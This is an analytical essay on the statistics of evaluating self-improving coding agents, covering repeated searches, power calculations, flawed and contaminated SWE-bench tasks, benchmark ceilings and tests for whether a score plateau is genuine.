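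|---|---|---|
| Without the archive | 26.7 points | 0.01 |
| Without self-improvement | 12.7 points | 0.04 |
| DGM Greedy | 10.7 points | 0.06 |

This is better evidence for self-improvement than the more expensive SWE-bench result. It still relies on a standard deviation calculated from three numbers, and it assumes that a version run only once would vary as little between searches as DGM. The scores also come from the same 50 tasks that guided the searches. If the reduced versions vary by 6 points between searches, the lead of 12.7 points is only about twice its standard error.

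### Twelve searches per method

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, by Erfan Darzi and two colleagues, makes a comparison with many more replications. It examines whether a program can tell which scaffold edits are promising before testing them. The predictor scores each proposed edit from the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarize the edit's text. A reduced version uses only the parent's success rate, and a third method chooses parents as HGM does.

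They ran each method twelve times with each of two language models on each of two benchmarks, Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. Every run of every method used the same number of test evaluations, 8,496 on HumanEval+ and 9,280 on Polyglot. One set of tasks guided the search and chose the final agent. Another 100 HumanEval+ or 145 Polyglot tasks served only to measure the final agent. The table gives the average success rate on these held-out tasks and the standard deviation over twelve runs:

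| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3 ± 2.2 | 57.4 ± 2.8 | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 22.0 ± 2.5 |
| Parent's rate only | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 4.5 | 84.2 ± 2.7 | 23.0 ± 2.9 |
| HGM's parent choice | 86.5 ± 4.7 | 64.0 ± 3.9 | 85.1 ± 2.4 | 25.7 ± 2.9 |
| Full predictor | 86.6 ± 2.8 | 65.2 ± 4.2 | 87.0 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 4.0 |

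The starting scaffold in the first row involves no search, so its scores vary by 2 to 3 points only because the same agent attempts the same tasks again. Subtracting the variance of these scores from that of the final agents' scores gives a rough estimate of σ_b. This estimate is about 3 points for the full predictor on Polyglot with either model (√(4.2² − 2.8²) for Claude Sonnet 4.5) and about 4 points for HGM's method with Claude on HumanEval+. The parent-rate version in the same column shows no visible extra variation. Twelve runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation, so the true value behind a reported 4 could be anything from about 3 to 7.

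Darzi and colleagues publish four paired intervals for the full predictor's lead, all on HumanEval+:

| Model | Compared with | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Parent's rate only | 2.83 | 0.65 to 5.01 |
| GPT-4o | HGM's parent choice | 1.92 | −0.87 to 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Parent's rate only | 1.25 | −0.83 to 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best early edit | 1.50 | −1.68 to 4.68 |

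(The best early edit is the highest-scoring of the 96 edits that each run tested to fit its predictor.) Three of the four intervals include zero. The fourth corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.016, which rises to about 0.06 after a simple correction for making four comparisons.

The paper gives no such intervals for Polyglot, where the leads are larger, but its means and standard deviations are enough to calculate unpaired ones. Against the parent-rate version, the predictor leads by 4.8 points with Claude (1.1 to 8.5) and by 5.4 with GPT-4o (2.4 to 8.4). Against HGM's method, the leads are 1.2 points (−2.2 to 4.6) and 2.7 points (−0.3 to 5.7). The predictor therefore probably works better on Polyglot than the parent's rate alone. It is still unclear, after twelve searches with each method, whether the predictor beats HGM's way of choosing parents.

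Pairing the runs of two methods helped very little. In the GPT-4o comparison with the parent-rate version, the interval implies that the twelve paired differences had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with the 3.8 expected from unrelated runs. In the comparison with HGM's method, the implied standard deviation was 4.4 points, compared with 3.6 for unrelated runs, so pairing widened the interval. Two searches that propose different edits share little variation for pairing to remove, unlike two agents tested on the same tasks.

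These searches are much smaller than DGM's. The scaffold is a prompt and a short loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once, and the predictor's search tests 24 edits after its initial fitting stage. Repeated searches can diverge more when they have more rounds and larger potential gains, so σ_b for DGM on SWE-bench could well exceed 3 or 4 points.

### Planning the number of searches

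Suppose two methods really differ by δ points, and final scores have a standard deviation of σ points across searches of the same method. To detect the difference four times out of five with a two-sided 5% test, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

searches. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 2 from the fact that both averages contain error. The required number grows with the square of σ/δ, so halving the difference quadruples the number of searches.

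| Standard deviation between searches | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 points | 28 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 points | 63 | 23 | 6 |

The formula assumes that σ is known. Estimating it from the same searches requires about one more search per method, 11 instead of 10. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a comparison using three searches per method would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

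Permutation tests give another reason why four searches per method is a sensible minimum. A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its p-value is the fraction of ways to divide the scores into two labeled groups that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three searches per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if every score from one method beats every score from the other. With four searches per method, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

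The σ in the formula includes measurement error, σ_m, which usually takes much less compute to reduce than the variation between searches, σ_b. With σ_b = 3 points and σ_m = 2.8 points, close to Darzi and colleagues' Polyglot results, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 11 searches per method. If each final agent attempts every held-out task four times instead of once, σ_m falls to 1.4 points and the number of searches drops to 7. Even perfect measurement would leave it at 6, because the variation between searches would remain.

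### What the published comparisons rest on

Apart from Darzi and colleagues' study, these comparisons have far fewer searches than the formula calls for. Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran HGM, DGM and SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), from the same starting agent. Each search had a budget of 800 evaluations (single attempts at single tasks). The main text gives one final score per method on each benchmark, without an interval:

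| Agent | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot, 59 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 solved | 12 solved |
| SICA | 30 | 15 |
| DGM | 32 | 16 |
| HGM | 34 | 18 |

The counts follow from the reported percentages. The Polyglot percentages fit a total of 59 tasks, which is the number of exercises in DGM's two task lists, counting the one that appears in both only once.

HGM comes first on both benchmarks, each time two tasks ahead of DGM. On SWE-bench that lead is 3.3 points, and its unpaired standard error is about 9 points without counting variation between searches. With a standard deviation of 4 points between searches, detecting a true difference of 3.3 points would take about 23 searches per method. SICA's SWE-bench search ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations because its queries had become too long for the language model. That could be a weakness of SICA or the result of one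 unfortunate edit, and we can't tell which from a single search.

The same comparison provides stronger evidence that HGM is faster. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench against DGM's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot against 2,385. These figures also come from single searches, but the ratios are large and HGM's design clearly explains them. HGM starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free, and it can stop testing a poor agent after a few tasks.

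Wang and colleagues also ran a larger HGM search, with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They tested its final agent on 207 tasks that are in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, but not in Verified. The agent solved 83 of them and the starting agent solved 72, a gain of 5.3 points with an unpaired standard error of 4.7. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved 82 with the same model. This supports the claim that HGM's agent was about as good as SWE-agent on these tasks, but not that it was better. The result also comes from only one search.

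The table below compares the designs. HGM creates a new agent when the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of existing agents. An 800-evaluation search therefore produces about 55 agents averaging 15 evaluations each, and an 8,000-evaluation search produces about 220 agents averaging 36 each.

| Study | Searches per method | Tasks per candidate | Attempts per task | Held-out tasks from a similar benchmark |
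|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | 1 | 10, 60 or 200 | 1 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | 3 for DGM, 1 score for each reduced version | 10, then 50 more | 1 | Full benchmark, including the search tasks |
| Wang and colleagues, three methods | 1 score each | About 15 on average for HGM | 1 | None |
| Wang and colleagues, larger search | 1 score | About 36 on average | 1 | 207 |
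| Darzi and colleagues | 12 | 48 or 64 | 1 | 100 or 145 |

Scores from separate papers can't make up for the missing repeats. DGM gained 30 points on SWE-bench in its own paper, starting from 20%. When Wang and colleagues ran it with newer models and a budget of 800 evaluations, it gained 13 points, starting from 40%. SICA rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, but gained 10 points in Wang and colleagues' interrupted search. Darzi and colleagues cite a score of 78.3% on 60 tasks for a later system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, which used yet another model. Ranking these systems by their published scores would mostly compare models, budgets and task sets, with an unknown amount of luck in each search.

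## How to recognize a benchmark ceiling

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that solved 47 tasks (78.3%) in a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, which leaves 13 to gain. But if ten of those 13 have tests that fail correct solutions, only three are within reach, and the score curve will soon flatten however good the later edits are. A forecaster who saw only the curve might conclude that self-improvement had stopped working.

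### Three limits that look alike on a plot

Faulty tasks are one reason a curve may level off below 100%. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the task description, so an agent can fix the bug and still fail.

A curve can also level off because too few unsolved tasks remain to show a gain. Suppose an agent solves 55 of 60 fair tasks, and a new version solves the other five without losing any. In a two-sided sign test, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. Six gains and no losses would give 0.03. So with one attempt per task, no new version can show a statistically significant improvement over an agent that already solves 55 of the 60.

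Finally, some tasks may be too hard for the fixed language model, whatever prompts and tools surround it. This is a limit of the system, not the benchmark, because a better model would solve those tasks and raise the score. It is also a finding about self-improvement, because it means that rewriting the scaffold can do little more to raise the score with that model.

Results for individual tasks can often separate the three:

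| Limit | Tasks that stay unsolved | Stronger model in the same scaffold | Repaired or harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | The same ones for every agent, with patches that look correct | Little change, unless the model has memorized answers | Repairs raise the score of an unchanged agent |
| Too few unsolved tasks | A handful, often different ones in each run | Little room to rise | Harder tasks separate agents that had tied |
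| The model's limit | The same ones under every scaffold, with patches that are wrong | The score rises | Repairs change little |

Liu and colleagues' results on Polyglot show how a change of model can help. Their evolved agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 210 of the 225 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same scaffold, the total was 218. At least eight of the 15 tasks that Qwen failed are therefore possible to pass, and the benchmark wasn't what held Qwen at 210. (The difference between the two totals is less than two standard errors, so it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek is better at these tasks.)

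The same check was uninformative on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45 of the 60 tasks with the evolved scaffold, two fewer than Qwen. A benchmark ceiling could produce that result, but DeepSeek also did much worse than Qwen with the starting scaffold, at 45.0% against 68.3%. The check requires a replacement model that is stronger under the test conditions. Liu and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models with extended reasoning turned off, which may be why they weren't stronger than Qwen.

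An apparent ceiling may come from the scaffold rather than the model. Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different scaffold, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8%. Someone who had tried only the weakest scaffold might have wrongly concluded that a fifth of the benchmark was beyond the model's ability. Failures can never prove that no scaffold would work, but they are stronger evidence of a ceiling when several very different scaffolds fail on the same tasks.

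### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

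In about 49 of these tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram generator in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution with a different function name fails immediately. In about 26 others, the tests check for behavior that the description leaves out. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven or so tasks had other problems.

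If no correct solution can pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest honest score is 418 out of 500, or about 84%. This is a rough estimate.

- OpenAI calls the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so an agent may pass some of them. It could guess a required name from the project's conventions, for example. The audit also included tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs.
- Nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved them consistently, few of them can have tests that fail correct solutions, but some may have tests that are too easy to pass. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench counted as successful failed tests written by the projects' developers. Flaws of that kind raise scores.

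Recent scores are well above 84%. Vals AI lists a score of 97.00% for Claude Opus 5, or 485 of 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that the auditors considered flawed. We can't tell from the total alone whether it remembered the answers, guessed the unstated requirements, or benefited from a later correction to the tests, or whether the auditors were too strict.

### How memorized answers raise a score

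SWE-bench tasks come from public code repositories, which many companies use to train their models. A model may therefore have been trained on the original fix, or on release notes describing it. This problem, called contamination, matters most for flawed tasks, because a model that has memorized the fix can supply a detail that nobody could work out from the task description.

OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If all 31 tasks were among the 82 flawed ones, and memory alone explained every success, the ceiling could rise from 418 tasks to 449, or about 90% of the benchmark.

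OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized answers. For each benchmark task, GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns trying different prompts to make the model recall the task or its solution. All three models reproduced exact details for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recalled the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

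These examples show that the models had seen at least some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from it. The Decoder, a news site, also suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. However, OpenAI's examples include its own model.

In a self-improvement search, the model stays the same, so whatever it memorized in training is equally available to the first and last agents. Contamination therefore mainly raises the whole curve. It could also steepen the curve if an edit helps the model use what it memorized. For instance, an agent that drafts several patches has more chances to reproduce the original fix. Such an edit would help more on old public tasks than on new ones.

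### SWE-bench Pro has similar problems

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

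An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each task, and this review identified 249 broken tasks. If nobody can pass a broken task, the two counts imply ceilings of about 73% and 66%, but the best score is higher than both.

Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, which makes them easier. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceilings to about 77% and 75%, still below 80.3%. So even by the more lenient count, at least 26 tasks that should have been very hard to pass must have been passed. The share of broken tasks indicates how many results need checking, but it is a poor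 substitute for a real ceiling because a score can exceed the limit it implies.

### Applying this to a 60-task subset

If the Mendel Gödel Machine's 60-task subset has the same share of flawed tasks as all of SWE-bench Verified, about ten of its tasks are flawed and the ceiling is about 50. The system solved 47, so a later agent could then gain only about three tasks. Even if it solved all three and still solved the other 47, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, which is too high to distinguish a real improvement from luck.

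The ceiling also changes how large the earlier progress looks. The starting agent solved 41 tasks and failed 19, and the final agent solved 47. The gain of six tasks is about a third of the possible improvement if all 60 tasks can be solved, but two thirds of it if the limit is 50.

The estimate of ten flawed tasks is uncertain. In a random sample of 60 tasks, the number of flawed ones would have a standard deviation of 2.7, so the ceiling could easily be between 45 and 55. This subset also isn't random. Liu and colleagues say they used the same 60 tasks as DGM, which all come from Django and Sphinx, and those projects may have more or fewer flawed tasks than average. There are only 13 failures, so reading them would be better than relying on the average.

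The figure of 47 tasks needs checking. Three of the paper's tables give 78.3%, which is 47 tasks, but a passage in an appendix gives 61.7%, or 37 tasks, for what appears to be the same result. The passage is probably wrong, because 61.7% is lower than the starting agent's 68.3%. If it were right, the agent would be 13 tasks below a ceiling of 50 and would still have plenty of room to improve on the benchmark. The task-by-task results would show which figure is correct.

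DGM's best agent solved only 100 of 200 tasks. At the average rate, about 33 of the 200 would be flawed, leaving 67 fair tasks unsolved. Even if flawed tasks were twice as common in DGM's set, 34 fair ones would remain. A benchmark ceiling therefore can't explain a flat stretch in DGM's curve. The agent's underlying model may explain part of it, since the same scaffold solved 119 of these tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

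### Read the failures and count the successes

The first check is to read the tasks that no candidate has solved, along with their tests, reference solutions and a few of the failed patches. If a patch fixes the described problem but fails because of an unstated requirement, the task is probably flawed. One such case, an Astropy task, explains seven of the changed verdicts in Ding and colleagues' rerun of DGM's patches. The task required a test that was never reported as passing in DGM's archived runs. The maintainers of one copy of the benchmark later dropped the test, but the copy that DGM's code loads still has it.

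Reviewers can disagree, as the counts of 200 and 249 for SWE-bench Pro show. A reviewer who reads only failures will miss tests that are too lenient, so it helps to include some solved tasks without identifying them. The findings need to stay out of the search because they would let the hidden tests influence the next edits.

The next step is to count the tasks that at least one candidate has solved. For each of these, the fixed model can produce a patch that passes the tests. If the best agent solves 100 tasks and all the candidates together have solved 130, at least 30 tasks beyond the best agent's 100 can be solved with the same model.

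But no single agent may be able to solve all 130 reliably. If a task has chance p of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 41 attempts. The number of tasks solved by at least one candidate therefore rises with the number of candidates, even if none is better than the first. Running the starting agent equally often on each task shows how much of this total comes from repetition. Memorized answers and lenient tests can also inflate it.

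A task without a single success may have had too few attempts. Only eight of DGM's candidates went through the full task set, so most of the last 140 tasks had about eight attempts each. A task with a 10% chance of success per attempt would remain unsolved after eight attempts 43% of the time. The Mendel Gödel Machine's search used 200 attempts on 60 tasks, or just over three per task, which is far too few to call a task impossible.

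### Test the reference solutions

The third check is to run each task's reference solution through the grader. If it fails, something is wrong with the task or with the tester's own setup. Ding and colleagues, who also studied SWE-bench Pro, found two tasks whose reference solutions failed in every setup they tried. However, they had disconnected the grader from the internet, and all of those runs logged network errors. The maintainers of a later version, which allows network access, report that one of the two reference solutions passes. They removed the other task.

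A reference solution that passes doesn't prove that the task is fair, because the tests may accept only that solution. Ding and colleagues show how missing software packages can cause this. They built an offline grader with the packages that the reference solutions needed, and tried it on 11 SWE-bench Pro tasks. All 11 reference solutions passed. They also tried 15 other patches that had passed when their own packages were available, and six failed. All six passed again once the missing packages were added. Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected problems, so six out of 15 isn't an estimate of how common such failures are. But the failures show that a grader needs to be tested on several different correct solutions.

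### Compare agents on repaired or harder tasks

If two agents are tied near the top of one benchmark, a harder one may separate them. Liu and colleagues took the scaffold that had reached 93.2% on the Polyglot subset, where only four of 59 tasks remained unsolved, and tested it on 60 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It solved 16 of the Pro tasks and 33 of the Multilingual tasks, compared with 10 and 25 for the starting scaffold. Both sets had plenty of unsolved tasks left on which a gain could show. Neither gain is significant alone, but the average gain is 11.7 points, or about two standard errors.

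The most useful agents to compare when checking whether the benchmark caused a flat stretch are those from the start and end of the stretch. A difference between them on harder tasks would suggest that progress had continued without showing in the benchmark scores. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the new tasks may be so hard that both agents fail nearly all of them, or may require skills that the edits didn't affect. The choice of tasks can matter too. Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to choose their two sets of tasks, so these aren't random samples.

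Repaired tasks stay closer to the original question, but both agents need new scores on them. Deleting ten impossible tasks from a set of 60 would raise the score of an agent that had solved 47 from 78% to 94%, even though the agent hadn't improved. The second version of SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2026, has 642 tasks. Its maintainers report that every reference solution passes, but Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that other correct solutions may still fail.

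### Plot log-odds as well as percentages

Percentages compress progress near the top. Suppose every successful edit doubles an agent's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. Starting from 50%, its score goes to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 5, although each edit has the same effect on the odds. A plot of the log-odds,

ln(p/(1 − p))

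shows these four gains as equal steps. If a curve flattens in percentages but keeps rising in log-odds, the percentage scale may be responsible for the flattening.

This formula treats 100% as the limit. If only c tasks are solvable, an agent that solves s of them has log-odds of ln(s/(c − s)), and a small change in c can matter a great deal. Here are both versions for a set of 60 tasks:

| Tasks solved | Score | Log-odds, all 60 solvable | Log-odds, 50 solvable |
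|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 41 | 68.3% | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 47 | 78.3% | 1.29 | 2.75 |
| 49 | 81.7% | 1.49 | 3.89 |

The Mendel Gödel Machine's rise from 41 to 47 tasks is a gain of 0.52 on the ordinary log-odds scale, or 1.24 if the ceiling is 50 tasks. DGM's rise from 20% to 50% is a gain of 1.39 on the ordinary scale, or 1.55 if the ceiling is 84%. Assuming a ceiling therefore more than doubles the Mendel Gödel Machine's apparent progress but makes little difference to DGM's.

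Log-odds also magnify the effect of luck near a perfect score. Going from 30 to 31 tasks out of 60 adds 0.07, while going from 58 to 59 adds 0.71, and a perfect score has no finite log-odds. The standard error of the log-odds is roughly √(1/solved + 1/unsolved), which grows quickly as the number of unsolved tasks approaches zero. Without error bars, a log-odds plot can therefore make one lucky task look like a large improvement. For the Mendel Gödel Machine, the 0.52 gain has an unpaired standard error of 0.42.

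## How to test whether a flat stretch is a genuine plateau

If the best score in a search stays at 48% for the last 34 rounds, the search may have reached its limit, or it may have kept producing better agents that a noisy test failed to detect. Before looking for a cause, it helps to work out how large a gain the test could have missed.

### How large a gain can go unnoticed

If run-to-run variation is as large as in the Qwen3-32B runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, one run of each agent on the same 60 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 16 points, as calculated earlier. ("Reliably" means four times out of five.) The same calculation gives these thresholds, in points, for more tasks or more attempts:

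| Tasks | One attempt per task | Four attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

DGM gained 30 points in 80 rounds, an average of 0.375 points per round. At that pace, two agents would have to be about 43 rounds apart for a single test of each on 60 tasks to reliably distinguish them.

DGM's own scores may be less noisy than this. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) re-analyzed DGM's public logs and compared each child with its parent on the tasks that both attempted. In the version without an archive, these differences had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Even if all of that variation was noise, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 9 points instead of 16. However, these agents scored around 20%, and noise is usually larger around 50%. For DGM on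 60 tasks, the smallest reliably detectable difference is probably between 9 and 16 points.

"No significant gain" is therefore poor evidence that there was no gain. Equivalence testing asks a more useful question. The analyst names the smallest gain that would matter, δ, before seeing the results, and then checks whether the data exclude it. For a plateau, only the upper end of the interval counts. If each agent goes through the whole task set r times and one run has a standard deviation of σ, the data exclude a gain of δ when

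measured gain + 1.645 × σ × √(2/r) < δ

The 1.645 gives the upper end of a 90% interval, and that upper end falls below the true gain only 5% of the time. If two agents get identical scores in one run each on 60 tasks, the interval runs from −9.4 to 9.4 points, so the later agent could easily be 5 points better. With ten runs each, the margin shrinks to 3.0 points. If the agents really are equally good, the interval from ten runs each will exclude a 5-point gain 87% of the time.

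The right δ depends on the forecast. At DGM's average pace, 34 rounds would add about 13 points, so setting δ to 5 points tests whether the search has slowed to less than 40% of that pace.

A flat curve can put a likely upper limit on the average gain per edit. In DGM's version without an archive, the best score rose only from 20.0% to 23.3% in 80 rounds. Rong He simulated this search with different average gains per working edit, assuming that the true effects of edits varied with a standard deviation of 2 points. When the average gain was 0.45 points or more, the best score stayed this low less than 5% of the time. The 26 working edits are therefore unlikely to have averaged half a point each, or 13 points in total, but smaller average gains remain possible.

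### Six causes and what they predict

**A plateau is genuine when no useful edits are left.** In a controlled experiment, Rong He had a small language model revise its own instructions. Some of the starting instructions contained a harmful rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Two kinds of eight-step revision loop and the GEPA optimizer all removed the rule, and accuracy on held-out questions rose by 13 to 15 points. When the starting instructions didn't contain the rule, the same three methods changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.6 points on average. They found little to improve beyond that one obvious flaw, although a better editor might have found more.

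**The benchmark has a ceiling.** *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better programs while revising its own search method. On PRISM, a task about model placement, Organon and three other search methods all finished with 26.2560. When four different methods stop at the same value to four decimal places, the task probably sets the limit. A curve can also flatten below a known limit. On a geometry problem about placing 11 points in a triangle, Organon finished slightly below a value that two of the other methods reached, so better solutions existed.

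**The gains are too small to detect.** This can also happen inside the search, if a new version must pass a statistical test before it replaces the old one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule to limit the chance of ever accepting an edit that doesn't help, and acknowledges that it also rejects real improvements. Suppose a new version must beat the old one at the 5% level in one run each on 60 tasks. It then needs a lead of 9.4 points, and a version that is really 3 points better will pass only 13% of the time. If the chance of any wrong acceptance in the whole 80-round search is limited to 5%, divided equally among the tests, the required lead rises to about 18 points. The same version would then pass about once in 300 tries, and the curve would stay flat even though every edit helped.

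**A lucky score can hide later gains.** In a best-so-far curve, every flat stretch begins with a record score, and record scores tend to overstate an agent's true performance. Later agents may therefore be better than the record holder and still score below the record.

**Most new candidates are broken.** When Wang and colleagues ran SICA on SWE-bench, the search hit repeated errors after 360 of its 800 evaluations. Extending its best score to the end of the budget would make more than half of the curve flat for a reason unrelated to the supply of useful edits.

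**The search stopped too early.** If each round has a 2% chance of producing a valuable edit, about half of all 34-round stretches will contain none. On a circle-packing problem, Organon went 17 attempts without progress. It then found that its best construction depended on running time, so the code alone couldn't reproduce it. After Organon began storing the arrangement as numbers, the score rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353. A report that ended during those attempts would have shown a plateau. The change in storage could explain the rise, but the paper calls for repeated runs to isolate the effect of such revisions.

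The causes predict different results when someone compares the best agents from the start and end of the stretch, changes the model, or continues the search from its stored archive:

| Cause | Rescore both agents | Harder or repaired tasks | Stronger model | Continue the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful edits left | About equal | About equal | Both agents improve; gains may resume if it writes the edits | Stays flat |
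| Benchmark ceiling | About equal | Later agent leads | Little change in score | Stays flat on this benchmark |
| Gains too small to detect | Later agent leads slightly after many runs | Slight lead, given enough tasks | Slight lead may persist | Rises slowly |
| Lucky record | Record holder drops; later agent matches or beats it | Later agent usually leads | Later agent usually leads | New records resume once agents pass the lucky score |
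| Mostly broken candidates | About equal | About equal | More candidates work if it writes the edits | Flat until more candidates work |
| Stopped too early | About equal | About equal | Both agents improve | Gains resume |

A stronger model can attempt the tasks, write the edits, or do both. It is best to change one role at a time, because using a stronger model only to attempt the tasks doesn't test whether a better editor would find more improvements.

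### A decision procedure

The cheapest checks come first, and an analyst can stop as soon as one of them explains the flat stretch.

1. Count the working candidates produced during the stretch and read the error logs. If few candidates worked, the search hardly tested whether useful edits remained.
2. Choose δ and the number of new runs. Then rescore the record holder and the highest-scoring agent created after it, using only new attempts.
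3. If the interval excludes a gain of δ, compare the same two agents on harder or repaired tasks.
4. If it excludes a gain there too, continue the search several times from the stored archive. Let a stronger model write the edits in an additional continuation.

Consider an invented 80-round search scored on 60 tasks. The best score rises from 25.0% to 48.3% by round 46, when agent A solves 29 tasks, and then stays level for 34 rounds. The best later agent, B, appears at round 71 and solves 28. Half of the children worked before round 46 and half afterwards, so broken candidates aren't the cause. The analyst sets δ at 5 points and runs each agent ten more times, which would cost about $7,000 at DGM's prices. The new scores could lead to any of these conclusions:

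| Agent A | Agent B | B's lead | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.5% | 47.0% | 5.5 points | 2.5 to 8.5 | A lucky record hid a real gain |
| 45.8% | 46.3% | 0.5 points | −2.5 to 3.5 | No gain of 5 points on these tasks |
| 44.5% | 47.0% | 2.5 points | −0.5 to 5.5 | Undecided |

If B leads by 5.5 points, the analyst can stop, because the search was still improving.

If B leads by 0.5 points, the analyst next tries both agents four times on each of 100 harder tasks. Suppose B again leads by 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 4.1. A hidden gain of 5 points is now unlikely, so the analyst continues the search three times for 30 rounds each. Each time, A and the best new agent get ten fresh runs. Suppose the new agents lead A by 1.8, −1.5 and 1.0 points. The 90% interval for the average lead, calculated with the t distribution, is about −2.5 to 3.4 points. The analyst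 can then report a genuine plateau, meaning that with this model and archive, another 30 rounds add less than 5 points on average.

At DGM's prices, all of this would cost about $57,000, more than two and a half times as much as the original search. A stronger editor could still change the conclusion. If it gained 9 points from the same archive and fresh runs confirmed the gain, there must have been useful edits left that the original model couldn't find.

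If B leads by 2.5 points, the interval includes both zero and 5, so the data are consistent with either a plateau or a gain that matters. If the true lead is 2.5 points, each agent would need about 33 runs for an 80% chance of excluding 5. The 23 extra runs of each agent would cost about $16,000. The analyst has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the interval looks convincing makes false conclusions more likely. If the money isn't available, the result stays undecided, but the interval is still worth publishing.

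### Why short curves fit several growth laws

A forecaster might try to skip these tests by fitting a curve to the scores. Suppose four agents, from rounds 20, 40, 60 and 80, solve 19, 23, 26 and 28 of 60 tasks. Their scores are 31.7%, 38.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of about 4 points. The table shows the least-squares fits of three common growth curves, where t is the round:

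| Growth | Fitted score (%) | Largest error on the four points | Forecast for round 160 | Forecast for round 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.5 + 0.25t | 0.8 points | 67.5% | 107.5% |
| Logarithmic | −1.1 + 10.8 ln t | 0.6 points | 53.9% | 61.4% |
| Saturating | 55.4 − 33.2e^(−t/59.7) | 0.1 points | 53.1% | 55.2% |

All three curves fit the points far more closely than we would expect given the noise. The linear curve's forecast for round 160 is about 14 points above the other two, and its forecast for round 320 is impossible. The logarithmic and saturating curves still agree to within a point at round 160, so even a search twice as long might not show whether progress levels off at 55%.

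The saturating curve has the smallest error, but this is weak evidence for saturation. If the last agent had solved 30 tasks instead of 28, a change well within its noise, the best-fitting saturating curve would be a straight line. Plotting the best score for all 80 rounds would not help, because most of those points repeat an earlier record. A curve with six records contains closer to six measurements than 80.

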